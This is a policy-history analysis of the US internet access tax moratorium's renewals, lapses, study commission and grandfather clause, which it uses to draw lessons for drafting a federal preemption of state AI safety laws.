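Wyden argued that a two-year ban would be too short. The study commission would report 18 months after enactment, in the spring of 2000, which would leave less than six months to act on its advice, and he named ten states whose legislatures did not meet every year. Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat and former governor, answered that the report would go to Congress, which meets nearly all the time. He added that another commission had recently taken only 15 months to work out how to restructure the Internal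 Revenue Service.

Graham also suspected that the extra time had a political purpose. He expected companies that found it "awfully nice and convenient" not to collect tax to use the years to build a coalition. Byron Dorgan of North Dakota guaranteed that members would return when the term ended to ask for an extension: "How about permanently? Make it a permanent extender." Dale Bumpers of Arkansas, who was retiring, expected that someone would eventually propose that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, or some other body study the matter a while longer. "They will buy it again, and we will extend it again," he said.

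These opponents of a longer ban had an interest in sounding the alarm, and they worried most about uncollected sales tax on online shopping, which the Act did not control. But they were right about the ban itself. Congress extended it in 2001, ordered a study from the auditor Bumpers had named as part of the 2004 renewal, and made the ban permanent in 2016. Bumpers was wrong, though, to think that the states would eventually become too short of money for Congress to keep refusing them.

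### Three long renewals and five short ones

The dates and laws in the table come mainly from the Congressional Research Service. Congress voted on the tax ban itself when it passed the first four laws, but from 2014 on it voted on much larger bills that included the ban.

| Signed | Law | Ban now ran to | Time added | Vote | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 21, 1998 | P.L. 105-277 | October 21, 2001 | 3 years | House by voice; Senate 96–2, both on separate bills | Catch-all spending law |
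| November 28, 2001 | P.L. 107-75 | November 1, 2003 | 2 years | Voice votes in both chambers | Stand-alone law |
| December 3, 2004 | P.L. 108-435 | November 1, 2007 | 4 years, the first of them retroactive | Senate 93–3; House under suspension | Stand-alone law |
| October 31, 2007 | P.L. 110-108 | November 1, 2014 | 7 years | House 402–0; Senate without a roll call | Stand-alone law |
| September 19, 2014 | P.L. 113-164 | December 11, 2014 | 40 days | None on the ban alone | Stopgap spending law |
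| December 16, 2014 | P.L. 113-235 | October 1, 2015 | Nearly 10 months | None on the ban alone | Full-year spending law |
| September 30, 2015 | P.L. 114-53 | December 11, 2015 | 10 weeks | None on the ban alone | Stopgap spending law |
| December 2015 | P.L. 114-100 | December 22, 2015 | 11 days | None on the ban alone | Stopgap spending law |
| December 18, 2015 | P.L. 114-113 | October 1, 2016 | 9 months | None on the ban alone | Full-year spending law |
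| February 24, 2016 | P.L. 114-125 | No end date | Permanent | Senate 75–20 on the whole customs law | Provision in a conference report |

The eight renewals were less deliberate than the count suggests. The three stand-alone renewals extended the ban by 13 years. The five that followed added a total of 23 months, and they look like a way of keeping the ban in force while Congress argued about something else.

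That argument over permanence had been going on since at least 2001. *Internet Tax Bills in the 107th Congress* (Noto 2001) lists 16 bills on internet taxes. Fourteen would have extended the ban, for terms ranging from eight months to permanent, and the other two did not address the question. No bill proposed letting the ban end, though it would have expired without one. Dorgan sponsored the eight-month bill, three years after telling the Senate that "at the end of 3 years we are done". He had also sponsored a bill to extend the ban for more than four years, provided that states could require distant sellers to collect sales tax.

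A senator who had predicted and deplored the extensions was now proposing two, because the renewal was the only internet tax bill that had to pass, and anyone who wanted something from Congress on online sales tax had to attach it there. On November 15, 2001, Dorgan and Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, offered their bargain as an amendment that would have made the ban on access taxes permanent. Even the states' allies were ready to give up access taxes for good if they could get online sales tax in return. The Senate set the amendment aside by 57 votes to 43 and then passed the plain two-year extension by voice vote.

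The House repeatedly voted for more than the Senate would accept. In May 2000, well over a year before the first deadline, it voted for a five-year extension (Noto 2000, *Internet Tax Legislation*). It passed a permanent ban by voice vote under suspension of the rules in September 2003 (Noto 2004, *Internet Taxation*), and passed permanent bans again in July 2014 and June 2015. The Senate took up none of these bills as written, and Congress compromised on an expiration date. The Senate held out for a sunset each time, but the House could ask again every few years, and the ban would become permanent the first time the Senate gave in.

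The House finally made the ban permanent through a customs bill. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee writes a single text, which each chamber then votes on without amending. A February 2016 note by the law firm Sutherland records that the permanent ban was in the conference report on the Trade Facilitation and Trade Enforcement Act of 2015, which revamped customs and trade rules. A senator who liked the trade provisions but disliked the tax ban therefore had to vote on both together. *Congress gives final OK to banning local Internet taxes* (Fram, 2016), an Associated Press report, says that McConnell, by now majority leader, had cleared the way that week through an agreement with a Democratic leader. The sticking point was once again online sales tax. The Senate vote was 75 to 20, but the 20 votes against the bill don't show how many senators wanted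 to tax internet access.

Making the ban permanent took only a small change in wording. The 2004 version of the Act barred the taxes "during the period beginning" on one date and ending on another. The current text, in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023), omits that period, though the section is still headed "Moratorium".

### What happened when the ban lapsed

Congress twice let the ban lapse for more than a month. The first term ran out on October 21, 2001, and the renewal became law on November 28. The ban lapsed because its supporters could not agree on which extension to pass, not because any senator was holding out for expiry. On October 23, Noto records, an objection blocked George Allen's request to pass the House's two-year extension immediately, and another blocked Dorgan's request to pass his eight-month extension.

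The second lapse lasted thirteen months, from November 1, 2003, to December 3, 2004, and followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The House had already passed its permanent ban, which the Bush administration supported. In the Senate, Allen and Wyden also wanted a permanent ban, while Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican and former governor, proposed two years and McCain offered four. The senators also disagreed about whether the ban should cover high-speed telephone lines (DSL), which many states taxed as a phone service. In April 2004 they voted 74 to 11 to begin debate, according to Internet News' *Senate Likely to Extend Net Access Tax Ban*, and settled on McCain's four years by 93 to 3.

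The House then took no action on the Senate's bill for more than six months. *Congress to Vote on Internet Tax Ban* (Carlson, 2004) described a standoff between a permanent ban and a temporary one. The House accepted the temporary ban only on November 19, in the last days of that Congress. The Congressional Record's *Internet Tax Nondiscrimination Act* (2004) records the House taking up a bill "to make permanent the moratorium", but that title was left over from the original draft, and the ban in the text expired in 2007.

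During those thirteen months no federal law stopped a state from taxing internet access. California also let its own ban on local internet taxes expire on January 1, 2004, according to Nellen. Yet the states did almost nothing. Mark (2003) noted in *Senate Delays Internet Access Tax Vote* that no state had acted during the earlier lapse. In November 2004, a year into the second lapse, Maguire and Noto (2005) counted nine states with some form of tax on access in *Internet Taxation*. All nine states' taxes predated the ban, and the grandfather clause had protected them all along.

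The legislative recess does not fully explain why states held back during the lapse. Internet News' *'Net Tax Ban Renewal Hopes Fade for 2003* (2003) pointed out that most legislatures would not return until mid-January or February, but most of the lapse was still ahead when they did. States also did not always need their legislatures to act. Noto found in 1998 that all 12 states then taxing access had started by having their revenue departments rule that an existing tax applied. Any state with a broad enough sales tax could have tried the same in 2004.

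A better explanation is that state officials expected Congress to bring the ban back. *'Net Access Tax Debate Will Have to Wait* (Mark, 2003) reported that no state was likely to impose a tax while federal legislation was pending, and both sides in Washington expected a deal within weeks. The resulting law, enacted in December 2004, applied retroactively to November 1, 2003. If a state had started charging a 6% tax in March 2004 on a cable connection costing $45 a month, it would have collected $24.30 from each customer by the end of November, all of it within the banned period. The state could then have faced refund claims for money it had already spent.

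Congress also made sure that states gained nothing by rushing to adopt taxes during a lapse. The 2004 law temporarily protected taxes already in force on November 1, 2003, mostly taxes on DSL, but not taxes adopted afterward. After the 2001 renewal, the law likewise described one unbroken ban from October 1, 1998, to November 1, 2003, with no gap for that year's five-week lapse.

The states were interested in the money. By 2004, 27 of them were collecting taxes on DSL lines, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Congress Bans States from Taxing Internet Access* (2004). They taxed where they believed the ban had never applied, but not where Congress was about to ban taxes again. A sunset gives states their power back in practice only if they expect to keep it, and few people in state government could have expected that in 2004.

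The lapse also weakened the case for the ban. Opponents of renewal had argued in 2001 that few states wanted these taxes and that there would be no rush to impose them if the ban ended (Noto 2002, *Extending the Internet Tax Moratorium and Related Issues*). The lapse lasted thirteen months without a rush, which seems to support their argument, but it was a poor test because states expected a retroactive ban. Nobody in Congress used the experience as a reason to stop renewing the ban.

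### Why renewal kept winning

Members of Congress who let the ban expire would have had to explain it to people who pay internet bills. Expiry alone would not have raised anyone's taxes, since a state still had to act, but members could be accused of raising taxes anyway. In February 2004, Nellen records, the National Taxpayers Union attacked Alexander's proposal as a "stealth tax hike", even though it would have extended the ban for two years. Openly supporting expiry would have been even harder to defend. Dorgan had described this kind of pressure in 1998, when he complained that mail-order companies told their customers to send postcards to any member who raised the subject of uncollected sales tax.

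The taxes were small. Maguire and Noto calculated that a 7% tax would add $1.54 a month to a $22 dial-up subscription and $3.15 to a $45 cable connection. The internet provider AOL told a Senate committee in 2003 that taxes could add $5 to $10 a month to broadband, or 11% to 22% of a $45 bill. States that applied a sales tax to access charged between 4% and 6.25%, not counting local taxes. AOL's higher figure was more useful in a campaign, though it may have been based on the heavier taxes on telephone service.

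The floor debates fit this account. Alexander, who led the resistance to a permanent ban, said he had "yet to run into a senator who really wants to tax Internet access", as quoted in Internet News' *Governors*. He and most of the ban's other critics had fought over its length and definitions. Many renewals passed by voice vote, which leaves no record of who objected, so the lopsided totals may overstate enthusiasm for the ban. They do show that almost no one wanted to be recorded as opposing it. Twelve years later, Fram wrote that lawmakers "leapt at an election-year chance" to show their opposition to internet taxes.

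Renewal also cost the federal government almost nothing. It raises little from sales taxes and expected to collect its share of the internet economy through income tax on profits, as Noto explained in 1998. The revenue Congress was giving away belonged to the states. In a 2003 report, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that works on state budgets, asked why state and local governments should be forced to subsidize internet access while the federal government paid nothing.

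Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, a member can formally object to a bill that imposes large costs on states without paying for them. No House member could do so in 1998 because the House considered the moratorium bill under suspension of the rules, which also suspends such objections. The objection was available in the Senate, where the bill passed 96 to 2. The law had some effect later. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that abolishing the grandfathered taxes would cost states and localities $80 million to $120 million a year, well over the law's threshold of $59 million for that year. The House bill would have abolished the taxes at once, but the Senate kept them until 2007.

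Congress protected taxes that states were already collecting but gave little thought to taxes they might have collected later, which explains a lot of the votes. It is hard to rally a legislature around money that has never appeared in its budget. In the 2004 deal, Congress protected existing access taxes for three more years, gave Wisconsin a special deadline and guaranteed fees that Texas cities charged phone companies. There was no reliable figure for the loss to all the other states. White (2007), in *Internet Access Tax Moratorium*, testimony from the renamed Government Accountability Office, told senators that the total effect on revenue was unclear because nobody could know what states would have taxed without the ban. By 2014 one estimate put the potential loss at up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming that every state and locality would have applied its sales tax to internet access.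 The seven states that still taxed access were collecting $563 million.

The usual explanation for laws of this kind, that the winners organize and the losers don't, is only partly true here. Technology companies and anti-tax groups did organize, and Noto reports a fear in 2001 that a long extension would let the industry grow strong enough to stop any attempt to tax it, much as Graham had warned. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *A Five-Year Extension of The Internet Tax "Moratorium"* predicted in 2000 that Congress would be unlikely to return to the subject after enacting a long ban. But the governors were organized too. Pew Charitable Trusts described them in 2004 as lobbying just as hard as the industry, and Internet News' *U.S. House Votes to Extend Internet Tax Ban* reports that 39 of them opposed the five-year extension in 2000, along with Wal-Mart and Sears.

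The governors weakened their position by bargaining over the length of the ban with people who wanted it to be permanent, since that kind of bargaining tends to end in an extension. They asked for two years in 1998 and accepted three. In 2004 their association backed Alexander's two-year extension on the ground that a temporary solution was better than "permanent confusion". Their lobbying did keep an expiration date in the law until 2016 and protect the money some states already had.

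Must-pass bills explain less of this history than the warning about slipped-in renewals suggests. The first three renewals passed as standalone bills, with enough votes that they needed no procedural tricks. Spending bills mattered later, when the Senate was stuck on permanence and online sales tax, because they removed the risk of another lapse. A second thirteen-month lapse in 2014 might have forced a negotiation in which states had some leverage. Instead, Congress renewed the ban five times without a separate vote, each time setting a deadline on or close to the day government funding was due to run out, so the next spending bill could carry the next renewal.

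### Would an AI override expire?

The strongest force behind the tax ban's renewals would be weaker for an override of state AI laws, because no household would see a new line on a bill when the override ended. State rules would come back, such as a duty to report a dangerous incident or to tell a patient that a chatbot is answering. A member of Congress who let that happen could tell voters that their state had regained the power to protect them. Industry would warn about the return of a patchwork of state laws, which would cost companies money but which few voters would feel directly. This alone is reason not to expect an AI override to be renewed by votes like 93 to 3.

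The June 2026 draft's design could change that, because its federal audits would end on the same date as its ban. A member who voted to let the law expire would appear to be voting against safety. Renewal would then depend on the fear of having no federal safety rules, which could easily be stronger than the fear of a tax that kept the internet tax ban in place.

Renewing an override of state AI rules would cost the federal budget about as little as renewing the tax ban did. Enforcing the June draft's federal rules would cost money, but stopping states from enforcing theirs would cost almost nothing. The unfunded-mandates objection would probably be even weaker than in 1998, because its threshold is measured in dollars and states would lose authority but very little revenue. The Byrd Rule, which complicated the 2025 AI moratorium, would not block a renewal attached to an ordinary spending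 law.

The states' losses from an AI override would be much less hypothetical than those from the tax ban. When the tax ban lapsed, a state without an access tax had to create one by statute or ruling, but if an AI override lapsed, a state with a safety law still on the books could probably enforce it immediately. Officials in California, New York and Illinois could name the statutes they had lost and say what those laws had required. In 2004, Congress took care to protect states from losses that specific. States with no AI law would be in the position most states were in over internet taxes, and Congress might treat them the same way.

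A lapse would also work differently because a state can refund a tax after the fact but can't make a company unpublish a safety report or undo a test. With state laws back in force, companies would have to decide within days whether to comply, and some would comply to be safe. But a state attorney general who expected Congress to restore the override and wipe out any penalties might hold off from suing, just as revenue departments held off from taxing. The tax ban's short lapses suggest that officials do wait, but they are little evidence of what would happen if a serious AI incident occurred during one.

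The wording of the sunset therefore matters more than its length. No Congress can bind the next one, so a clause forbidding renewal would be ineffective, and a clause requiring a separate vote on renewal could be waived or repealed in the same spending bill that contains the extension. A sunset has more force if it changes what happens by default when the sunset date arrives.

The most useful change would be for the federal duties to end later than the ban on state laws, or not at all. If the ban then expired, the states would regain their power and the audits would continue, so members of Congress could let that happen without voting against safety.

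Drafters could also let states pass laws during the ban that take effect the day after it ends. The House text of 2025 would have allowed this, but under the June 2026 draft a state would have no law ready when the ban ended, as was true of most states in November 2003. A legislature with a law waiting to take effect would oppose renewal much more strongly than one that only had the power to pass one.

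A promise that any later renewal will not apply retroactively to a lapse would also help, though less. A future Congress could break the promise, but only openly, and until then state officials deciding whether to enforce their laws could rely on it. States had no such promise in 2004. The deadline should also fall well away from October 1 and December, when spending bills tend to come due, though that protection lasts only until the first short extension moves the date.

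Congress kept to two of the Act's deadlines, both of which ended exemptions for states. It let the temporary protection for state taxes on DSL run out in November 2005, and in 2016 it set June 30, 2020, as the last day for the remaining taxes on internet access and kept to that date. But it extended or removed every deadline that would have ended the ban itself.

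## The study commission and the exemption for existing state taxes

In 1998, Congress made a temporary ban easier for states to accept by offering two safeguards. A commission would study internet taxes and propose a lasting arrangement, and states that already taxed internet access could keep doing so. The commission reported on time but didn't agree on the main question. Fewer states used the exemption over time, and when seven were left, Congress decided to abolish it, effective in 2020.

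### Nineteen seats and a two-thirds rule

The Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce had 19 members. Three were the secretaries of commerce and the treasury and the US trade representative, or their delegates. Eight represented state and local governments, and one of them had to come from a place with no sales tax and another from a state with no income tax. Congress reserved the other eight seats for online businesses, telephone companies, local shops and consumer groups. Party leaders in the House and Senate chose the 16 non-federal members. Republicans, who controlled both chambers, picked ten, and Democrats picked six.

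Congress gave the commission 18 months to examine how governments taxed online sales, how untaxed sales affected shops and state budgets, and whether states could agree on common definitions of taxable goods. The commission could include a finding or recommendation in its report only if two-thirds of its serving members, or 13 of the 19, agreed to it. Seven members could therefore block one, even by abstaining, because the threshold was based on serving members rather than votes cast.

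That gave the states' representatives a veto over the commission's recommendations but no control over the ban. The 1998 Act did not tie the end of the ban to the commission's success or require Congress to vote on its recommendations. An earlier committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998* (1998), had a section on expedited consideration of the recommendations, but the final law left that section out. Noto observed that the Senate bills did not even require the commission to draft a federal law on collecting sales tax from distant sellers. If the members deadlocked, the ban would run to its end date and Congress would decide what came next without their recommendation.

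### Eleven votes in Dallas

James Gilmore, the Republican governor of Virginia, chaired the commission, which voted on most of its proposals in Dallas on March 20 and 21, 2000. Six members, who were executives from AT&T, Time Warner, America Online, Charles Schwab, MCI WorldCom and Gateway, had prepared a plan. As Nextgov's *Compromise eludes Internet tax group* (2000) described it, the plan would extend the moratorium by five years, repeal the federal tax on telephone service, and exempt digital goods and their physical counterparts, such as books and music, from sales tax. States would meanwhile simplify their sales taxes, after which a legal "pathway" might open for them to make distant websites collect tax, though the plan did not specify how.

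Eleven members voted for the plan, one voted against it and seven abstained, which left it two votes short of the threshold. Grover Norquist and a consultant for a trade group, the Association for Interactive Media, joined the six executives in voting yes. Norquist's group, Americans for Tax Reform, would cite the tax ban 25 years later as a reason to preempt state AI laws. The other three yes votes came from the state and local seats: a Virginia legislator, a California tax official and Gilmore himself. The other five state and local members and the Clinton administration's three officials cast the no vote and the abstentions. They had told the panel that they would vote no or abstain to keep the proposals below the threshold, according to InternetNews' *Internet Tax Debate Continues*.

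Michael Leavitt, the Republican governor of Utah, was one of the eight. The Michael O. Leavitt Center for Politics & Public Service's *Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce* gives his side of the dispute. He objected most to a proposal to "clarify" when a state could tax the profits of an out-of-state business, which he took to mean a physical-presence test. Under that test, a credit card company with thousands of Utah customers but no office there would owe Utah no income tax, while a Utah bank offering the same card would. He complained that the business members insisted on all or nothing, which also prevented possible agreement on easier matters such as telephone taxes. This is the losing side's account, but it fits the voting record, in which one proposal after another on domestic taxes received the same 11 votes in favor.

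The eight holdouts proposed their own plan, under which states would adopt common definitions, simpler returns and a single rate per state for distant sellers. In exchange, Congress would let the states that did so require distant sellers to collect their tax from January 2004. Ron Kirk, the mayor of Dallas, called the tax breaks in the business plan "a huge money grab", while David Pottruck of Charles Schwab called the business plan a middle ground.

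Both sides wanted simpler state taxes. Leavitt wrote that nearly all the commissioners also agreed on banning access taxes and discriminatory taxes. He thought taxing access was bad policy, but he opposed a permanent federal ban because he wanted each state to choose. The two sides disagreed about what the states would get in return. A successful commission would probably have helped the states trade the power to tax internet access for the right to collect sales tax from distant websites, the bargain that Dorgan and Enzi tried to strike in the Senate a year and a half later. When the commission deadlocked, the states lost that chance and the ban stayed in place.

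Leavitt blamed the deadlock partly on the commission's membership. The law listed local retailers and consumer groups among the interests that should fill the business seats, but no retailer sat on the commission and, according to his center, nobody really represented consumers. He believed one retailer would have been enough to bring consensus. It's hard to know whether he was right, but a shopkeeper who had to charge sales tax while a website did not would have had a strong reason to back the states, and two such members would have denied the business plan its majority.

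### What the commission sent to Congress

Only three subjects won two-thirds support on the commission. Fifteen members voted to recommend that states be free to spend leftover federal welfare money on computers and internet training for poor families. Sixteen voted to advise care over privacy in any new system of tax collection, and eighteen voted to call for a permanent halt to tariffs on internet transactions. These recommendations did not settle whether states could tax internet access or make distant websites collect sales tax.

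The commission did send Congress an answer to that question. Its lawyer, Thomas Griffith, advised that the two-thirds rule applied only to findings and recommendations, and that a simple majority could decide what else went into the report. The 11-member majority therefore included its plan as "majority policy proposals", with a note that these were not formal recommendations. One proposal was to make the ban on access taxes permanent and end the exemption for states that already had such taxes.

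The members approved the report in a conference call on March 30, according to the transcript of the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce's *Final Meeting* (2000). Gene Lebrun, who represented a body that drafts uniform state laws, asked for a delay because he had not seen the final wording. His request failed by 10 votes to 7. Leavitt asked to file a minority report. Gilmore replied that the report would leave out positions that had not prevailed, but that each commissioner could attach a statement of up to a thousand words. The report then passed by 10 votes to 8, with one executive absent from the call. The eight who voted no were the same eight who had withheld their support in Dallas.

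The holdouts had kept the business plan from becoming a recommendation, but the report sent to Congress included that plan in its body and their own plan in the personal statements at the back. In the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce's *Commission Approves Report to Congress* (2000), Gilmore said the commission had fulfilled its charter "in both letter and spirit".

Congress had meant the ban to last only until it could act on the report. But within weeks the House voted to extend the ban for five years, as the 11 members had proposed, and in 2001 Congress settled on two years and set up no new commission. The states went ahead with simplification on their own, following Leavitt's outline. They hoped that Congress would reward them with the power to make distant sellers collect, as Maguire (2006) explained in *State and Local Sales and Use Taxes and Internet Commerce*. The Supreme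 Court gave them that power in 2018.

The commission made a real effort, with 18 members joining the last call and the staff writing a dozen drafts. But the companies already had what they most needed, because no new state tax on internet access could begin during the debate. They wanted more from Congress but could live with deadlock. The states' members could block a bad recommendation, but they had no way to make the delay hurt the companies.

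### The thirteen exempt states

The exemption benefited states that had acted early. To keep its tax, a state had to show that it had "generally imposed and actually enforced" it before October 1, 1998. This meant that either the state's tax agency had publicly applied the tax to internet access, so that providers had a reasonable chance to know about it, or the state had generally been collecting it. A broad sales tax law that might cover internet access was not enough. States that had started taxing access by administrative ruling, as all those in Noto's 1998 survey had, could qualify easily.

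Senator Frank Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, tried to stop the exemption on October 7, 1998. He complained in the Congressional Record (1998) that North and South Dakota could go on taxing internet access while Alaska could never start, and he called the result "a piece-meal moratorium, not a real moratorium". He also warned that the exemption would teach legislatures to rush through a tax on each new technology before Congress could intervene. Congress kept the exemption, but its October 1 cutoff fell three weeks before the president signed the bill, so states could not qualify by passing a tax after seeing the final text.

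The Congressional Research Service counts thirteen states that could use the exemption at the start. Its later lists include eight of them. New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin were taxing access in both 2006 and 2016. Tennessee appears only on the 2006 list and Hawaii only on the 2016 one. Hawaii must have qualified in 1998, since no state could join later, so the 2006 list probably left it out by mistake. The other five states had dropped out by 2006. Even the taxes that survived could be modest. Texas, for example, did not tax $25 of a customer's charges.

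The 1998 Act let these thirteen states keep their existing taxes, so the governments with money at stake were unlikely to oppose it. The remaining likely opponents were states like Alaska, which lost only the option of imposing such a tax. The exemption also gave the thirteen a reason to accept short renewals. They had little cause to fight an extension that kept the exemption, but they needed to resist a permanent ban that ended it.

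### How the group shrank

In December 2004, Congress extended the ban to DSL, which put tax revenue at stake in more states. The original Act had excluded telecommunications services, and by then 27 states were using that exclusion to tax DSL lines. Congress let them keep those taxes only until November 1, 2005, while the older taxes on internet access stayed protected until 2007.

Twenty-seven states have 54 senators, a majority, which may help explain why the Senate insisted on some protection, though senators don't vote simply as agents of their state treasuries. The grace period gave these states' tax departments eleven months to adjust before losing the money. Once it was over, most of the states had nothing left to defend at the next renewal.

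Some states gave up more taxes than the law required. White's office, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the ban didn't cover the network capacity that internet companies buy from other carriers. But officials in some states, like industry representatives, believed it did, so those officials said they would stop taxing that capacity as early as November 2005.

The 2007 renewal extended the exemption for seven years but withdrew it from any state that had repealed or nullified its access tax since 1998. Before that, such a state could have argued that it still qualified because it had taxed access before October 1998, and its legislature might have revived the tax in a bad budget year. After 2007 these states no longer had that option, so they had little reason to help preserve the exemption for others.

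By 2016 seven of the original thirteen states remained, which reduced the group's senators from 26 to 14. Blocking a bill in the Senate takes 41 votes, so neither group could have done it alone, but thirteen states would have needed far fewer allies. The sums were small for most of the governments concerned. White reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the exempt states would lose about 0.1% of their tax revenue without the taxes. Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016 and gave the seven states until June 30, 2020, to replace the revenue. The Multistate Tax Commission confirms that the exemption expired that year.

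That law did what 11 commissioners had proposed in 2000, when they fell two votes short of a formal recommendation. Several states had given up their taxes voluntarily in the meantime, and the short DSL exemption was a compromise, so nobody seems to have planned these steps to isolate the last few states. They still had that effect, because each change left fewer governments with taxes to lose, and nothing in the law let the number grow again.

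### An exemption for existing AI laws

None of the main AI proposals clearly exempts state laws simply for being already in force. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because it bars only "new" obligations, but its sponsors apparently meant it to preempt the existing safety laws too. Adding a cutoff date would make that provision a real grandfather clause. The floors proposed in November 2026 would make an exemption unnecessary because any state could keep or pass stricter rules.

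A grandfather clause for existing state AI laws would help supporters of a federal override because it would satisfy the states with the most to lose and leave the objections to states that had not yet passed any such laws. California, New York and Illinois should expect this protection to weaken as the tax exemption did, particularly if a later bill withdrew it from states that had amended their laws. A sales tax can stay unchanged for twenty years, but a law about testing AI models will need regular revision. If California shortened a deadline for reporting incidents after the cutoff, a company could argue that the state had passed a new law and lost its protection. A useful exemption would have to specify how far states may amend the laws it protects.

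The cutoff date would matter too, because a bill that protected the AI laws in force on some future date would encourage legislatures to pass more before then. Murkowski's worry about such a race applies better to AI than it did to taxes, since legislatures are already passing AI laws quickly. Congress avoided giving states that incentive in 1998 by choosing a date that had already passed when the bill became law.

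States with exempted AI rules might keep more allies than the states with exempted internet taxes did. Ohio's access tax didn't benefit people in Virginia, but if California makes a developer publish its safety plan, people in Virginia can read it. Other states would therefore have some reason to defend California's exemption. AI companies would also have more reason to oppose it, since one large state's rules can govern how they work everywhere.

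### Putting the federal rule first

The 2025 House text created no commission and set no deadline for the national framework its supporters expected, so the states would have had even less assurance than they had in 1998. The June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act are much better on this point because each puts federal duties in the same bill as the ban instead of relying on a study to lead to them later.

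Both bills rely on licensed outside reviewers for the largest companies, and setting up licensing takes time, which could still leave a gap in oversight. If a state law stopped applying the day the president signed the bill and the first licensed audit happened two years later, the state would have given up a working rule two years before its federal replacement was in place. Under a three-year ban, the federal audits would operate for only the final year.

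Congress could close the gap by making the ban start only when the federal rule is in force, and stop if a court or a later administration suspends that rule. Leavitt's group designed a similar plan in 2000, under which no state could make distant sellers collect tax until an independent body, such as the General Accounting Office, had verified that the state had simplified its system. State AI laws could likewise stay in force until the same auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, had verified that the federal AI rules had taken effect, that licensed reviewers existed and that companies had begun to file reports.

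This condition would change who is hurt by delay. In 2000 the business members could accept deadlock because the ban continued regardless. Here, companies that wanted a single national rule would have to help finish it, because state law would apply until then. An agency hostile to regulation could still stall, and companies that disliked the federal duties more than the patchwork of state laws might welcome that. But the states would keep their laws in the meantime, so the delay would at least not hurt them.

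Under the 1998 Act, an internet provider could claim the tax ban's protection only if it offered new customers software for blocking material harmful to minors. An AI bill could likewise exempt a developer from a state's safety law only while the developer met its federal duties. If it skipped a required audit, the state law would apply again, and the state attorney general could enforce it without waiting for the federal government to act.

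If Congress preferred to study the problem first, it could at least restore the guaranteed vote that the House committee contemplated in 1998. But under a two-thirds rule, that vote would have covered only computers for poor families, privacy and tariffs. Ending the ban automatically if the commission failed to agree would be stronger, but it would let seven members who disliked the ban kill it by abstaining. If Congress instead required a federal rule before the ban could start, it would be easier to check whether that rule existed than whether commissioners were acting in good faith.

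A later Congress could delete any of these conditions, just as Congress deleted the moratorium's sunset. But it would have to do so while state AI laws were in force and governors were defending them, whereas in 2001 Congress only had to extend a ban that had already kept most states from having a tax to defend.

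## Who lobbied for and against each ban

Hardly any company had a reason to want taxes on internet bills, so the tax ban met little resistance from business. AI companies, however, disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In the 2026 elections, two political networks with money from rival AI companies, their executives and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars, much of it against each other. One network wants a single set of national rules to replace state AI laws.

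### The companies behind the tax ban

Christopher Cox, a California Republican in the House, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat in the Senate, sponsored the tax ban. Oregon had little to lose from it because the state has no sales tax that could apply to an internet bill. Before the ban's first term ended in 2001, the two men proposed making the ban on access taxes permanent and extending the ban on discriminatory taxes by five years, according to InternetNews' *New Internet Tax Bill Proposed*. Their bill also offered to help states and localities simplify their tax collection, which suggests that even the sponsors expected the states to want something in return.

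Online services such as America Online were prominent supporters of the ban in its early years. Extending it to DSL helped telephone companies, which in some states had to add a tax that cable companies selling a similar connection usually did not. Cable companies competed for the same customers, but they also gained from the ban because it protected them from having to collect such a tax.

Anti-tax groups such as Americans for Tax Reform and the National Taxpayers Union warned members of Congress that voters would blame them for new taxes. By 2014 the ban's supporters could take its popularity for granted. Wyden told the Senate in *Wyden Floor Statement Urging Support for the Internet Tax Freedom Act* that the law was "extraordinarily popular among the American people".

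Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but give one spending total for all of them, so they don't show how much the phone companies or anyone else spent on the tax ban.

### The governments and shops on the other side

Most of the opposition came from governors, state legislators, counties, cities and state tax officials, who mostly wanted the ban to stay temporary. *Senate pulls the plug on taxing Internet access*, the National Association of Counties' account of the final vote, says counties wanted Congress to have to reconsider periodically whether the internet still needed protection. It credits counties and other state and local groups with eight "short-term extensions", though one of them lasted seven years.

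The counties had more at stake than the sales tax on internet bills. Many local governments charge cable companies a franchise fee for running wires along public streets, and federal law caps the fee at 5% of cable revenue. A household that pays $80 a month for cable television can bring its city up to $4 a month. If the household switches from cable to streaming, the city loses that money, and the tax ban stops it from making up the loss by taxing the internet connection. The ban therefore cost local governments more as television moved online, and nobody had promised to compensate them. Public-employee unions had a similar interest because the same budgets paid their members.

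Wal-Mart and Sears opposed the five-year extension in 2000 for a different reason. They wanted websites to collect sales tax too, and the renewal bill was their best chance to get that requirement. They did not particularly want internet access taxed, so they were powerful allies for the governors only until they got what they wanted on sales tax.

### The bargain over online sales tax

That shared interest eventually produced the Marketplace Fairness Act. The bill would have let states that simplified their sales taxes require out-of-state sellers to collect the tax if those sellers had more than $1 million a year in remote sales. It would have ended the physical-presence rule for those sellers.

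Big retailers lobbied hard for the bill. One estimate put their spending at over $50 million before the Senate vote, though it may include lobbying on other subjects. Online companies were split, with Amazon joining Walmart in support and eBay and Overstock opposed. The Senate passed the bill in May 2013 by 69 votes to 27, but House leaders would not bring it to a vote. In December 2014 Steve Womack, the Arkansas Republican who sponsored it in the House, took a group of 30 House Republicans to see Speaker John Boehner, who refused again.

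The House wanted a permanent ban on internet access taxes, and Senate supporters of the sales-tax bill wanted the House to act on sales tax. Those senators, including Mike Enzi, Lamar Alexander and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, tried to make Congress consider the two together. Their pressure helps explain the five short extensions of 2014 and 2015, because agreeing to a permanent ban would have meant giving up the only thing the House wanted from them. Linking the two never got the sales-tax bill through the House, but it kept the tax ban temporary for nearly two more years.

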